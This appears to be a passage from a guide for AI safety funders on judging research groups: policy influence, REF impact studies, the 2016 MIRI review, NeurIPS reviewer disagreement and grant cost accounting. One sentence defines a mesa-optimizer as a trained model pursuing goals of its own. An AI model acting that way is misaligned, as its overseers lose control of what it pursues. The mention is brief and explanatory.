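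- **The sponsors.** A California State Senate analysis names the bill's sponsors as Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. METR is not among them.
- **The companies.** Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. This would still leave METR some indirect credit, since it helped to start the practice.

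Several people who know the subject believe that the company policies shaped the law. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call them a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and EU regulation, and Anthropic wrote that the principles behind them helped inform all three. Holden Karnofsky considers "have an RSP-ish policy" a substantial part of the most promising regulation. But Karnofsky developed the idea with METR and now works at Anthropic, and none of these accounts cites a draft or an official to confirm the link. METR claims only that it prototyped an approach on which many developers later built their policies. Coefficient Giving's Berger and Oehlsen jointly credit six organizations for this type of policy, including METR, Anthropic and a UK government department.

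The evidence that METR influenced the EU's Code of Practice is mostly that their content is similar. The Code asks developers to define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. That resembles METR's "limits", but the drafters could have taken the idea from the companies' own policies, and the AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

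The public evidence establishes that ARC contributed to SB 294, but not that anyone drafting SB 53 or the Code used METR's work directly, or that either document would have been weaker without it. Wiener's staff could say which of ARC's suggestions they kept, and the Code's drafters could say where the risk tiers came from. Even if they confirmed METR's influence, it would cover only part of what METR proposed. Karnofsky doesn't think any regulation has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in development, and Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause in February 2026.

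### Citations in the International AI Safety Report

Governments also learn about research through summaries. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, leads the project, and more than 100 experts contribute. The report reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can manage them, but it doesn't recommend particular policies.

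The report's writers cite work they consider relevant to a question governments care about. A citation doesn't mean that an official read the work or that the writers agreed with it. Because researchers do most of the writing, a citation is better evidence of expert judgment than of government use. It is still more informative than an ordinary academic citation, because the writers have to cover the whole subject for readers outside the field and can cite only a small part of the existing work.

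An evaluator can estimate how much of the cited work comes from each kind of institution by drawing a random sample of the references and looking up the authors' affiliations. Government reports, company documents and news articles need their own categories, and joint papers need the same credit rule as in the list of outputs. With a sample of 200, a true share of 30% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to compare universities with independent nonprofits as a whole, but too imprecise for one small group. If Redwood had written 1% of the references, the sample would contain about two of its papers and could easily contain none. For a single grantee, the evaluator should search the full list. Since universities employ far more researchers, the evaluator should also divide the total for each kind of institution by the amount of relevant work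 it produced.

A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning from the report's first edition that acting early on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. So the report did reach people working on a law. But the passage is a general judgment by the report's writers, and nobody could fairly credit it to any one of the studies they had read.

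### How the UK assesses university impact

The UK's Research Excellence Framework is the most developed system for checking claims like these. Besides having experts score papers, it assesses the effects of university research outside universities. In the 2021 round, this impact made up 25% of a department's result.

Departments submitted case studies of up to five pages. Each had to describe the research, cite up to six of its outputs, explain who benefited and how, and list up to ten sources that could corroborate the account, such as an official's letter or a government document. The research had to be of at least two-star quality and to have made a distinct and material contribution, meaning that the impact would have been absent or much smaller without it. Panels of academics and research users then scored each case study for reach (how widely the benefits spread) and significance (how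 much difference they made).

Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, report that 20% of the case studies from the 2014 round concerned informing government policy and 17% concerned parliamentary scrutiny. They compared the panels' scores with citations in Overton, where Adie works, and found a correlation in some disciplines. Health, economics, social care and the environment had enough policy citations for useful analysis. Computer science isn't on that list, which is another reason to be careful when using Overton to evaluate alignment groups.

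The system is expensive. The consultancy Technopolis estimated that the whole 2014 round cost £246 million, including about £55 million that universities spent on the assessment of impact. That £55 million works out to about £8,000 for each of the 6,637 published case studies. A later official estimate for the entire 2021 round was £471 million. A university can spread such costs across many departments, but an independent group with five employees would have to take time from its research.

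The assessment also has biases that a safety funder would inherit by copying it. Universities choose which case studies to submit, so the results include successes but no failures, and no one can use them to calculate how often research has an effect. Good writing also raises scores. Reichard and colleagues (2020) compared high-scoring and low-scoring case studies from 2014 and found that 84% of the high-scoring ones described benefits to specific groups and gave evidence of them, compared with 32% of the low-scoring ones, which more often described the activities meant to produce an impact. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in impact, but some probably comes from having a professional writer. The rules also count preventing harm as an impact, but it is much harder to find evidence that a disaster was prevented than evidence that a guideline was introduced.

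A funder could use the format without most of the expense. It could ask an academic group and an independent group for two pages each on their most successful attempt to influence policy and one that failed, with the names of two officials to contact about each attempt. Asking about a failure would reduce the selection problem.

### Which groups have an advantage

Measures of policy influence tend to favor independent groups that work on policy full time. An official who has two days to prepare a briefing is more likely to use a six-page report than a 40-page conference paper. A nonprofit that splits one project into five briefs also gives officials five documents to cite, and the Overton database may list the same document twice if two organizations publish it jointly.

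Living near a capital helps too, since much of the work happens in meetings. Adam Billen of Encode and Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action testified beside Wiener at one hearing on SB 53, according to CalMatters' transcript. A researcher in another state could have written a better analysis of the bill and had no part in the discussion. Some groups also lend staff to government, and Coefficient Giving supports fellowships that help people start careers in government offices. A former colleague inside a ministry can explain a paper to the people who need it, but citation counts may miss this influence because officials seldom cite their colleagues.

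Universities have a different advantage in their standing. When Newsom wanted advice that both sides would take seriously, he turned to experts led by people from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code. Governments can appoint a professor to such a position with less risk of seeming to favor an advocacy group or a company. The Research Excellence Framework also gives British academics a financial reason to collect letters from officials, so they may have better records of their influence than an equally influential nonprofit.

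These advantages mostly belong to senior academics and policy specialists. A technical alignment group, whether academic or independent, will usually score close to zero if it has no one whose job is to talk to officials.

### Good ideas that nobody promotes

Some advocates of AI regulation argue that low uptake is a poor measure of the quality of governance research. In their view, the field already has plenty of good proposals but too few people to turn them into legislative text, find a legislator to introduce them and keep pressing until they pass. They partly blame funders, because many grantmakers have research backgrounds and find a paper easier to judge than a lobbying campaign.

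SB 53 partly supports the argument. It had three sponsoring organizations and a senator who had worked on the subject for two years, yet it still changed considerably before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted assessments of models used only inside a company from the public disclosure requirements. Those amendments probably resulted more from bargaining than from new research. The veto of SB 1047 supports the argument more clearly, because a group whose work had informed that bill could not have pointed to a resulting law in 2024, however good the work was.

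But the people making this argument stand to benefit from it, because it implies that funders should pay for more advocacy. It can also excuse research that no advocate could use. Some papers never identify who should act on them, and some make proposals that are unworkable or would do more harm than good, which officials are right to ignore.

When a proposal has had little uptake, an evaluator can often find out whether the cause is a lack of promotion or the proposal itself by asking a few people who draft legislation to read it. If they could turn it into a clause and nobody has asked them to, its low uptake is no reason to mark the researchers down, and the funder might do better to pay someone to promote it than to commission another paper. If advocates have already taken it to several legislative offices and heard the same practical objection each time, the proposal is more likely at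 fault.

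## Asking experts to judge the work

Expert review requires someone to read the work, unlike a citation count or a record of use. But experts disagree more than most funders expect, and many have ties to the people they are judging. Careful planning reduces both problems but doesn't remove them.

### Planning the review

An evaluator can run a review in five steps:

1. Choose the work. A group's own selection shows the best it can do, while a random draw from its list of outputs shows what it usually does. A funder hoping for a few large successes should give more weight to the group's own selection.
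2. Choose some reviewers from outside AI safety who can check the technical work, and some from inside it who understand why the group is doing it. Record every tie, including past co-authorship, shared employers, friendships and competing research programs.
3. Ask for separate scores for technical quality and for relevance to safety, and collect them before the reviewers talk to each other.
4. Send the group the reviews without the reviewers' names, and let it reply before the funder decides.
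5. Report every score with its reasons. Scores of 2, 3 and 10 average 5, and so do three 5s, but only the set with the 10 suggests a possible breakthrough.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, followed most of these steps when it reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2016, and it published much of the record.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI, an independent nonprofit, turned to full-time technical research in 2013. It worked on "agent foundations", which uses mathematics to describe how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. MIRI hoped this research would make advanced AI easier to control. The work didn't fit any standard academic field, so Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people clearly qualified to judge it.

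MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. One was about how a theorem-proving program can reason about programs like itself. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored papers by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more people like them. It also wanted to avoid papers that one of its advisors, Paul Christiano, might have written with MIRI. Both reasons were sensible, but they affected which papers the reviewers read. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, had also listed a paper on how agents can predict other agents like themselves. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) gave that paper at least a 40% chance of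 being called "good" by an outside reviewer, higher than for any paper the reviewers read.

The technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written results. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research program and its relevance to safety. The staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss their findings.

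The two kinds of reviewer filled in different forms, both included in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Outsiders judged novelty, technical quality and clarity, and estimated how long someone else would need to get similar results. Advisors judged whether the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI had in mind was real, how much the paper would help if it was, and how promising the work looked compared with other safety research.

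The reviews of the theorem-proving paper show why it helps to ask these questions separately. The outside reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written and thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. One advisor rated it about as promising as other safety research. The other rated it less promising than usual, mainly because they expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proofs. An overall score would not have shown that MIRI may have done difficult work well on a problem that might never arise.

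Two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, a paper on predicting the results of long computations, disagreed about how hard its results were to derive, though neither considered them important. One wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks to replicate them and perhaps a month or two to write a correct argument. This reviewer also found gaps in the proofs.

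Open Philanthropy concluded that the reviewed work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the theorem-proving paper. The advisors thought the combined output was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that a supervised student would be substantially more productive. This was a harsh verdict on an organization that had spent $1.65 million in 2015, although it covered only five of MIRI's results.

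The funder considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It doubted its own assessment, partly because Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these subjects longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted to support unusual approaches, recognize MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. The amount was similar to what it expected to give strong academic groups, but it didn't consider MIRI's research alone as valuable as theirs.

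### MIRI's prediction and reply

Before the reviews began, the funder asked Soares to predict them. These were his forecasts for a typical outside reviewer of each written result:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two critical reviews |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews |
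| Theorem-proving paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | One very favorable review |

Soares correctly expected little enthusiasm overall, but he had thought the one clear success unlikely. He had also written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. When a reviewer found gaps in its proofs, Soares accepted that the argument was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

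MIRI had also made the broader prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time for discussion. If that was true, the poor reviews were weak evidence of a lack of progress. In an example with invented numbers, a funder starts with a 50% probability that a group has made progress, and a group without progress has a 90% chance of a poor review. If a group with progress has a 40% chance of one, a poor review lowers the probability of progress to 31%. If that chance is 80%, as MIRI's prediction might imply, the probability falls only to 47%.

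Asking for predictions is worthwhile because any group can say after a bad review that the reviewers missed the point. But a prediction of failure can also be an excuse prepared in advance, so the evaluator should ask what result would make the group think less of its work. Both sides should also agree in writing on what the sample can show. The funder thought Soares meant that the outside reviews would be uninformative but the advisors' reviews would still be useful. He had meant that these particular papers were little evidence of MIRI's technical ability, so MIRI was surprised by how much weight the funder gave the advisors' reviews.

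MIRI (2016) publicly described the reviews as "generally negative" and the criticisms as reasonable. It remained more confident than the reviewers that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were important steps, because the two papers had led directly to a more significant result that MIRI had not yet published.

Soares also answered the reviews point by point. When one reviewer asked why *Asymptotic Convergence* didn't use a standard forecasting method, he replied that an example in the paper shows the method failing. But the paper's other outside reviewer had doubted the argument built on that example. An evaluator should send such a reply back to both reviewers. In this case, MIRI drafted its written comments after the funder had made its decision, so they came too late to change it.

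### One strong review in 2017

The unpublished result was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. It treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits from them. In 2016 MIRI had not written up the result and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews, but no outsider saw it. The result MIRI considered its most impressive therefore got less independent scrutiny than the papers MIRI had already moved beyond.

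A year after its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year, mainly because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors thought highly of them. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had since made several other grants in the field.

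On balance, the advisors were still skeptical. Open Philanthropy concluded only that there was a stronger case for a "nontrivial chance" that MIRI's research was extremely valuable, not that it was probably valuable. One well-informed enthusiast can support that weaker claim even when most experts disagree, but would barely have changed an average of all the reviews.

Relying on one opinion is still risky, particularly if a funder keeps looking until it finds a favorable one. Suppose each qualified researcher has a 10% chance of loving a result that most of the others consider weak. Praise is informative if the funder asks only one person, but if it asks ten, it has about a 65% chance of hearing praise from at least one. An evaluator should therefore report how many people it asked and what the others said, and should look as hard for a strong critic as for a strong supporter.

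The new review also concerned only logical induction, so it gave little reason to think better of the four earlier papers. Dewey remained doubtful about the wider research program. In 2017 he put the chance that it would be very helpful at around 10%, largely because he expected other approaches to do more. The advisors had agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Today's frontier models use deep learning, which supports the skeptics on this point.

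When a group hasn't written up its best result, a funder can make a smaller grant and set a date for a second review once the paper exists. The $500,000 grant had roughly this effect, since it supported MIRI for a year and left the larger decision open. An unwritten result shouldn't count as a failure, but a presentation to two people, one of whom may have collaborated with the group, is a poor basis for a multimillion-dollar decision.

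### How often reviewers disagree

MIRI's reviewers were unusual in their subject but not in their disagreements. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who happens to review a paper. In 2014 and again in 2021, organizers gave about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, compared the results:

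| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 of the papers, but the larger 2021 experiment produced nearly the same result. Committees agreed even less about the best work. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common. This is a serious problem for hits-based giving, which depends on recognizing exceptional work. However, the committees also considered how much of the audience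 a paper would interest, so some of that disagreement wasn't about quality.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, divided the 2014 scores into three parts:

score = quality on which reviewers agree + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

On a ten-point scale, the variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once differences in leniency are removed, about half the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share.

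Given these figures, a small panel can establish little. Suppose two papers are equally good and each gets three different reviewers. The difference between their average scores will have a standard deviation of √(2 × (0.24 + 1.27) / 3), or about 1.0 point, so one paper will outscore the other by a point or more about a third of the time by chance. With two reviewers each, the standard deviation is about 1.2. If the same three people read both papers, their leniency cancels out and the standard deviation falls to about 0.9. An evaluator comparing a university group with a nonprofit should have the same reviewers read work from both, and shouldn't rank the two on a gap of one point.

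Reviewing more papers usually makes a group's average score more precise than adding reviewers per paper does. Suppose an evaluator can get 12 reviews of one group's work, and the papers vary in quality as much as the NeurIPS submissions did. If three reviewers read each of four randomly chosen papers, the average score will have a standard error of about 0.65 points, ignoring differences in how lenient reviewers are. If two reviewers read each of six papers, it will be about 0.57. Giving 12 papers one reviewer each would lower it to 0.46, but the evaluator couldn't see where reviewers disagreed. Two reviewers per paper is a reasonable compromise, with a third when the first two give very different scores.

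When experts' ratings are far apart, the evaluator should also find out why. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. Some splits reflected different views of a paper's value. In others, one committee had found a serious flaw that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. If a reviewer has found a real error, the evaluator shouldn't average that reviewer's rating with a favorable one from someone who overlooked the error.

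Panels are better at identifying weak work than at ranking strong work. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citations seven years later (0.05, compared with 0.22 for rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere). The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Citations are an imperfect test, for the reasons given earlier, but these results suggest using a panel to exclude unsound work and treating its ranking of the rest as tentative.

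Reviewers may disagree partly because they value different things but must give a single score. Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigor, significance and originality, which the organizers would combine by an agreed rule. For safety research, relevance should be a fifth score. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating agreement as proof of correctness, since two committees that judged papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. A panel drawn from one research community can likewise agree and still be wrong.

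Authors aren't a reliable alternative. In a survey of people who submitted papers in 2021, the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was about 26%. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time. A group's choice of its own best work may therefore depend on which member is asked.

### Language models as reviewers

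A language model can read everything a group has produced for much less than a panel would cost, so a funder may want to use one in place of some of the experts. The funder should first test the model on papers for which it has human reviews. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is a useful standard because both sets of reviews are public for every duplicated paper that the conference accepted. If a model agrees with either committee about as well as the committees agree with each other, it imitates a typical reviewer reasonably well. But those reviews may have been in its training data, so the test should also include newer papers whose reviews aren't yet public.

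Agreement with human conference reviewers would not show that the model can judge relevance to safety, which they don't score. Three runs of the same model are likely to share blind spots, so they don't amount to three independent reviews. The experiment on references described earlier suggests one such blind spot, since language models preferred heavily cited papers. Removing authors' names and affiliations might reduce the advantage of famous labs, though a model may still recognize a well-known paper.

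For now, the safest way to use a model is to have it search for specific problems, such as a gap in a proof or earlier work the paper doesn't mention, and have a person check each one. This approach would have suited *Asymptotic Convergence*, where the two outside reviewers found different problems. One found faulty steps in the proofs of two lemmas, while the other questioned the argument behind the paper's definitions and found one definition ambiguous.

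### One reader, many organizations

Few donors can recruit a dozen experts. From 2016 to 2021, a donor writing as Larks published a yearly review of AI safety organizations to help people decide where to give. Larks compared the job to a securities analyst's. Each review described the year's papers, judged what each organization had contributed, and weighed that output against its budget. Larks also considered whether someone outside the safety field would have written a paper anyway.

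In the 2016 review, for example, Larks called logical induction very impressive and thought few people outside MIRI would have produced most of its work. Larks weighed this against MIRI's spending of about $1.75 million that year. The review also criticized Open Philanthropy's evaluation for not comparing MIRI with any other organization, and for choosing papers by newer staff. Larks argued that productive recruits can hide a decline among longer-serving staff.

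A single reader applies one standard to everyone, which a changing panel can't do, but every organization's assessment then depends on that person's knowledge and taste. Larks admitted to not following the mathematics in *Inductive Coherence*, and generally didn't check proofs. The 2016 review focused on published articles more than blog posts, which disadvantaged groups that wrote mainly on forums. It also credited the safety organization instead of the university when an author was affiliated with both, which helped independent groups. To catch mistakes, Larks sent organizations drafts of the sections about them.

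Comparing output with budgets became harder over time. By 2021 the Future of Humanity Institute, an academic group at Oxford, couldn't share its finances because the university had apparently barred it from raising money. By then Larks also had many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, and told readers to assume a conflict with any organization in the review. Much of the best work came from companies that didn't need donations. Larks gave that year's donation to the LTFF, partly because several of the organizations doing the best research were well funded or disclosed too little to evaluate.

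Larks stopped writing the reviews because the work had become too large and somewhat painful, and Larks couldn't tell how many people it helped. As the field grew, Larks spent more time collecting information and less time analyzing it. Some donors said the reviews had been useful, occasionally years later, but they usually didn't say how much money they had moved. An organizer at Manifund later offered to pay for new editions. A funder who wants this kind of review every year should probably pay for it from the start, hire an assistant to collect the papers and budgets, and ask donors which decisions it changed.

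### Familiar methods and familiar people

Academic reviewers tend to judge work by the standards of their own field. One outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* described MIRI's researchers as smart but lacking "real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was studying a related problem and found that approach more interesting. The reviewer also objected that the paper's algorithm would take impractically long to run. Soares replied that existing ideal methods couldn't be computed at all, so a slow algorithm was progress. He also said that MIRI deliberately chose questions that didn't suit established methods because it expected to contribute more there.

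Such a reply may be right, but it could also excuse almost any unpopular research. Dewey saw two reasons not to blame the reviews mainly on academic prejudice. The reviewers generally summarized the papers accurately, and some admired the theorem-proving paper, which was just as far from the mainstream. But he also thought MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which few professional philosophers had taken up. He attributed this to social dynamics and poor communication. Lack of interest from academics is therefore evidence against a piece of work, but it isn't conclusive.

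Academic conventions can also hide why a paper matters. Larks noticed that a 2021 paper on imitation learning by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda never used the term "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that pursues goals of its own. The accompanying forum post explained that the paper addressed this danger. Reviewers who saw only the paper could have judged its mathematics but might have missed its purpose, so the evaluator should give reviewers both the paper and the post.

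Reviewers from inside the safety community are more likely to understand the work's purpose, but they also have loyalties. All four advisors who reviewed MIRI had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed a different research program based on machine learning. According to MIRI, the funder had already expressed interest in funding work related to that paper. The advisors were therefore comparing MIRI's program with alternatives that included their own. Their criticism could still be right, and their expertise in one approach may be why they could see the weaknesses of another. Personal ties can also make reviewers more lenient. Larks objected to the personal ties, including shared housing, that Open Philanthropy had disclosed in its MIRI review.

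People in a small community may also avoid criticizing one another in public. Larks described an unspoken rule of ignoring poor work, and several times learned only by chance that respected colleagues had persuasive objections to research Larks had admired. Anonymous reviews help bring out such objections, but the group can often guess who wrote them, so the evaluator should recruit some reviewers who don't depend on the group's goodwill or its funder.

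Because of these biases, academics tend to favor university groups, and community members tend to favor independent ones. Suppose outside academics give a university group's papers an average of 7 and a nonprofit's an average of 5, while reviewers from the safety community do the reverse. Both groups average 6, but calling that a tie would hide that the ranking depends on whom the funder asked. The reviewers' written reasons are more useful here than their scores. If the academics marked the nonprofit down for errors in its proofs, the funder should take that seriously whatever the safety reviewers think, but if they mainly disliked its unfamiliar terminology, the funder can give their scores less weight.

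## Working out cost and what would have happened anyway

Experts can judge a group's work without knowing what it cost, but a funder deciding where to put the next grant also needs a cost figure that covers the same items for every group and an estimate of what each group would have produced without the money. Careful bookkeeping can bring the cost figure close to the true cost, but the estimate of what would have happened anyway will always be partly a guess.

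### Adding up the full cost

A grant total understates the cost of most research, because other people pay for part of it. The evaluator should list everything that went into the outputs, whoever paid:

| Cost | University group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Student stipends, postdocs' salaries and part of the professor's salary | Full salaries and benefits, or a living allowance for a lone researcher |
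| Overhead | The university's buildings, administration and data storage | Rent, accounting and management |
| Computing | University clusters, grants and donated credits | Purchased computing, funders' clusters and donated credits |
| Donated time | Unpaid supervision and outside co-authors | Mentors, advisors and volunteers |
| Costs that others meet | The university and government grants | Other donors, and labs that give free access to models |

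Pay is usually the easiest cost to find. Arb Research, a consultancy, estimated in 2024 that a doctoral student costs US government funders about $60,000 a year and that the LTFF pays about $80,000 a year to support a researcher. Technical staff at private organizations earned base salaries of $200,000 to $300,000. The cost of a professor's time is harder to work out. MIT's summary of its research costs (2026) includes only "some compensation for faculty" among a project's direct costs. If a professor spends a fifth of the year on a project and the grant covers none of that time, the full cost should include a fifth of the professor's salary and benefits.

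Some support never appears in a budget. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research on trustworthy AI, offers grantees time on its own computers, credits for using frontier models, and help from software engineers. METR gets free use of the labs' models. The Alignment Project's *Cost Guidance* lists in-kind contributions among the costs that applicants can't claim, so an evaluator relying only on those budgets would miss them. The evaluator can value model access at the provider's list price and donated hours at what the person's employer pays. Both are upper estimates of what the group would have spent itself, since people use more computing when it's free.

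### Overhead and who pays it

Overhead, or indirect cost, covers things that a project shares with other projects, such as buildings and accountants. US universities negotiate overhead rates with the federal government. *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts typical rates at 50% to 70% of direct costs. UCLA charged 57.5% for research on campus in fiscal 2025, and MIT's *FY27 Provisional Federal Research Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* sets a rate of 62% from July 2026 for most federal agencies.

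AI safety funders pay much less for overhead. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs, so a $110 grant can include at most $10 of overhead. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* has the same limit, and Schmidt Sciences applies a 10% limit to nonprofits as well as universities. The Alignment Project is more generous, covering all eligible costs and letting applicants claim 20% of labor costs as overhead, or more if they can justify it.

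A 10% limit on overhead can mean 10% of the total award or 10% of direct costs. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call by five funders, illustrates Schmidt Sciences' limit with $100,000 in overhead on a $1 million award, which is about 11% of direct costs. Under Coefficient's rule, which limits overhead to 10% of direct costs, a university could claim at most about $91,000 from the same award. The evaluator should convert every budget to one definition before comparing them.

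The gap between a university's rate and a funder's limit can be large. If a project at MIT has $100,000 in direct costs, all subject to the 62% rate, the full cost is $162,000. Coefficient would pay $110,000, leaving a gap of $52,000. According to MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs*, the university covers such gaps with both central and departmental money. Georgia Tech accepts a US charity's lower limit if the charity publishes it and applies it to all grantees.

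However, the $52,000 probably overstates what the project adds to MIT's spending. The rate is an average for the whole campus, and it helps pay for radiation safety and hazardous waste disposal as well as desks and servers. MIT would also maintain most of its buildings whether or not one more student worked on alignment. An evaluator who wants to know the additional cost should ask the department what it had to buy for the project, and use the official rate only as an upper limit.

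British universities also pay for part of the research that others fund. Universities UK's *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026) warns that efficiency savings can't close the gap left by a system that pays 80% of the full cost of research. Across all their research, UK universities recovered 66.6% of the cost in 2023–24, down from 69.3% a year earlier, according to UKRI (2025), the main public research funder. For each £1 of research income, the full cost was about £1.50. Not all of the extra 50p was cash, because the official definition of full cost includes a margin for future investment. In August 2026, Times Higher Education's *Universities’ research costs shortfall rises again* (2026) put the shortfall in England and Northern Ireland at almost £5.5 billion.

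An independent group has no university to cover the difference. A University of California page quotes the Ford Foundation's admission that its 10% limit "in no way allows for covering the actual costs to administer a project", and Ford doubled the limit to 20%. A nonprofit whose project grant has a 10% limit has to pay the rest of its rent and accounting from general donations, which may come from the same funder. Lone researchers have a similar problem, because the five-funder call requires them to find an eligible nonprofit to manage the award, and such sponsors usually charge a fee.

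Comparing only grant totals makes university groups look cheaper than they are. Whether the funder should also count the university's money depends on what the university would otherwise have done with it. If the university would have spent the $52,000 on chemistry, the funder has drawn new resources into AI safety and can reasonably count only its own $110,000. But if the university would have supported the professor's alignment research anyway, its contribution isn't a benefit of the grant. The evaluator should report both the cost to the funder and the total cost to everyone, since a group can be cheap by one measure and expensive by the other.

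Universities may not be able to keep contributing as much. The National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, tried in 2025 to cap overhead at 15%. Courts blocked the cap, and the government let its deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass in April 2026, as Rock-Torcivia reported. In May the White House budget office proposed that agencies prefer applicants with lower overhead rates when all else is equal, according to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026). Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) reports that Congress has barred the office from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026. If federal agencies pay less overhead, universities will have less to spare for projects whose funders pay only 10% overhead.

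### Average and marginal cost

A total cost leads to two different figures per output:

average cost = all spending / all outputs

marginal cost = the grant / (outputs with the grant − outputs without it)

Suppose a nonprofit spends $2 million in a year, including a $500,000 grant, and produces 20 outputs. Its average cost is $100,000 per output. If it would have produced 18 without the grant, the marginal cost is $250,000 per additional output. A funder deciding whether to give more needs to know the marginal cost, because it shows what the grant bought rather than how productive the group is as a whole.

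Marginal and average cost can differ in either direction. If others already pay a team's salaries, a small grant for computing might allow it to finish four stalled papers at a marginal cost far below the average. Expansion often costs more than the average. The $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI would have paid for four to six more researchers, at $250,000 to $375,000 each. Dividing MIRI's whole budget by its staff could have given a quite different figure.

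The effect of a grant to a university group is hard to estimate because students publish anyway. A doctoral student without a safety grant will often find a teaching post or a place on a government grant, so the safety grant may change the subject of the papers more than their number. Suppose a funder pays $250,000 to support a student for five years, and the student writes five safety papers. If the student would otherwise have written five papers, two of them on safety, the grant added three safety papers at about $83,000 each. Dividing the grant by all five papers gives $50,000 each, which is too low because it includes the two safety papers the student would have written anyway. If the student's professor had no previous interest in safety, the grant may have led to all five, and perhaps to later students' papers as well.

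For a nonprofit, the difficulty is that another funder might have stepped in. Imagine a $1 million grant to a nonprofit that then produces 10 useful outputs. Without the grant, there was a 70% chance that another safety funder would have paid the same amount. It is tempting to multiply 10 by 30% and credit the grant with three outputs. But the other funder didn't have to rescue the nonprofit, so it still has its $1 million. If it spends that on its next-best project, which produces eight outputs, the calculation changes:

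grant's effect = (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 8) = 8.6 outputs

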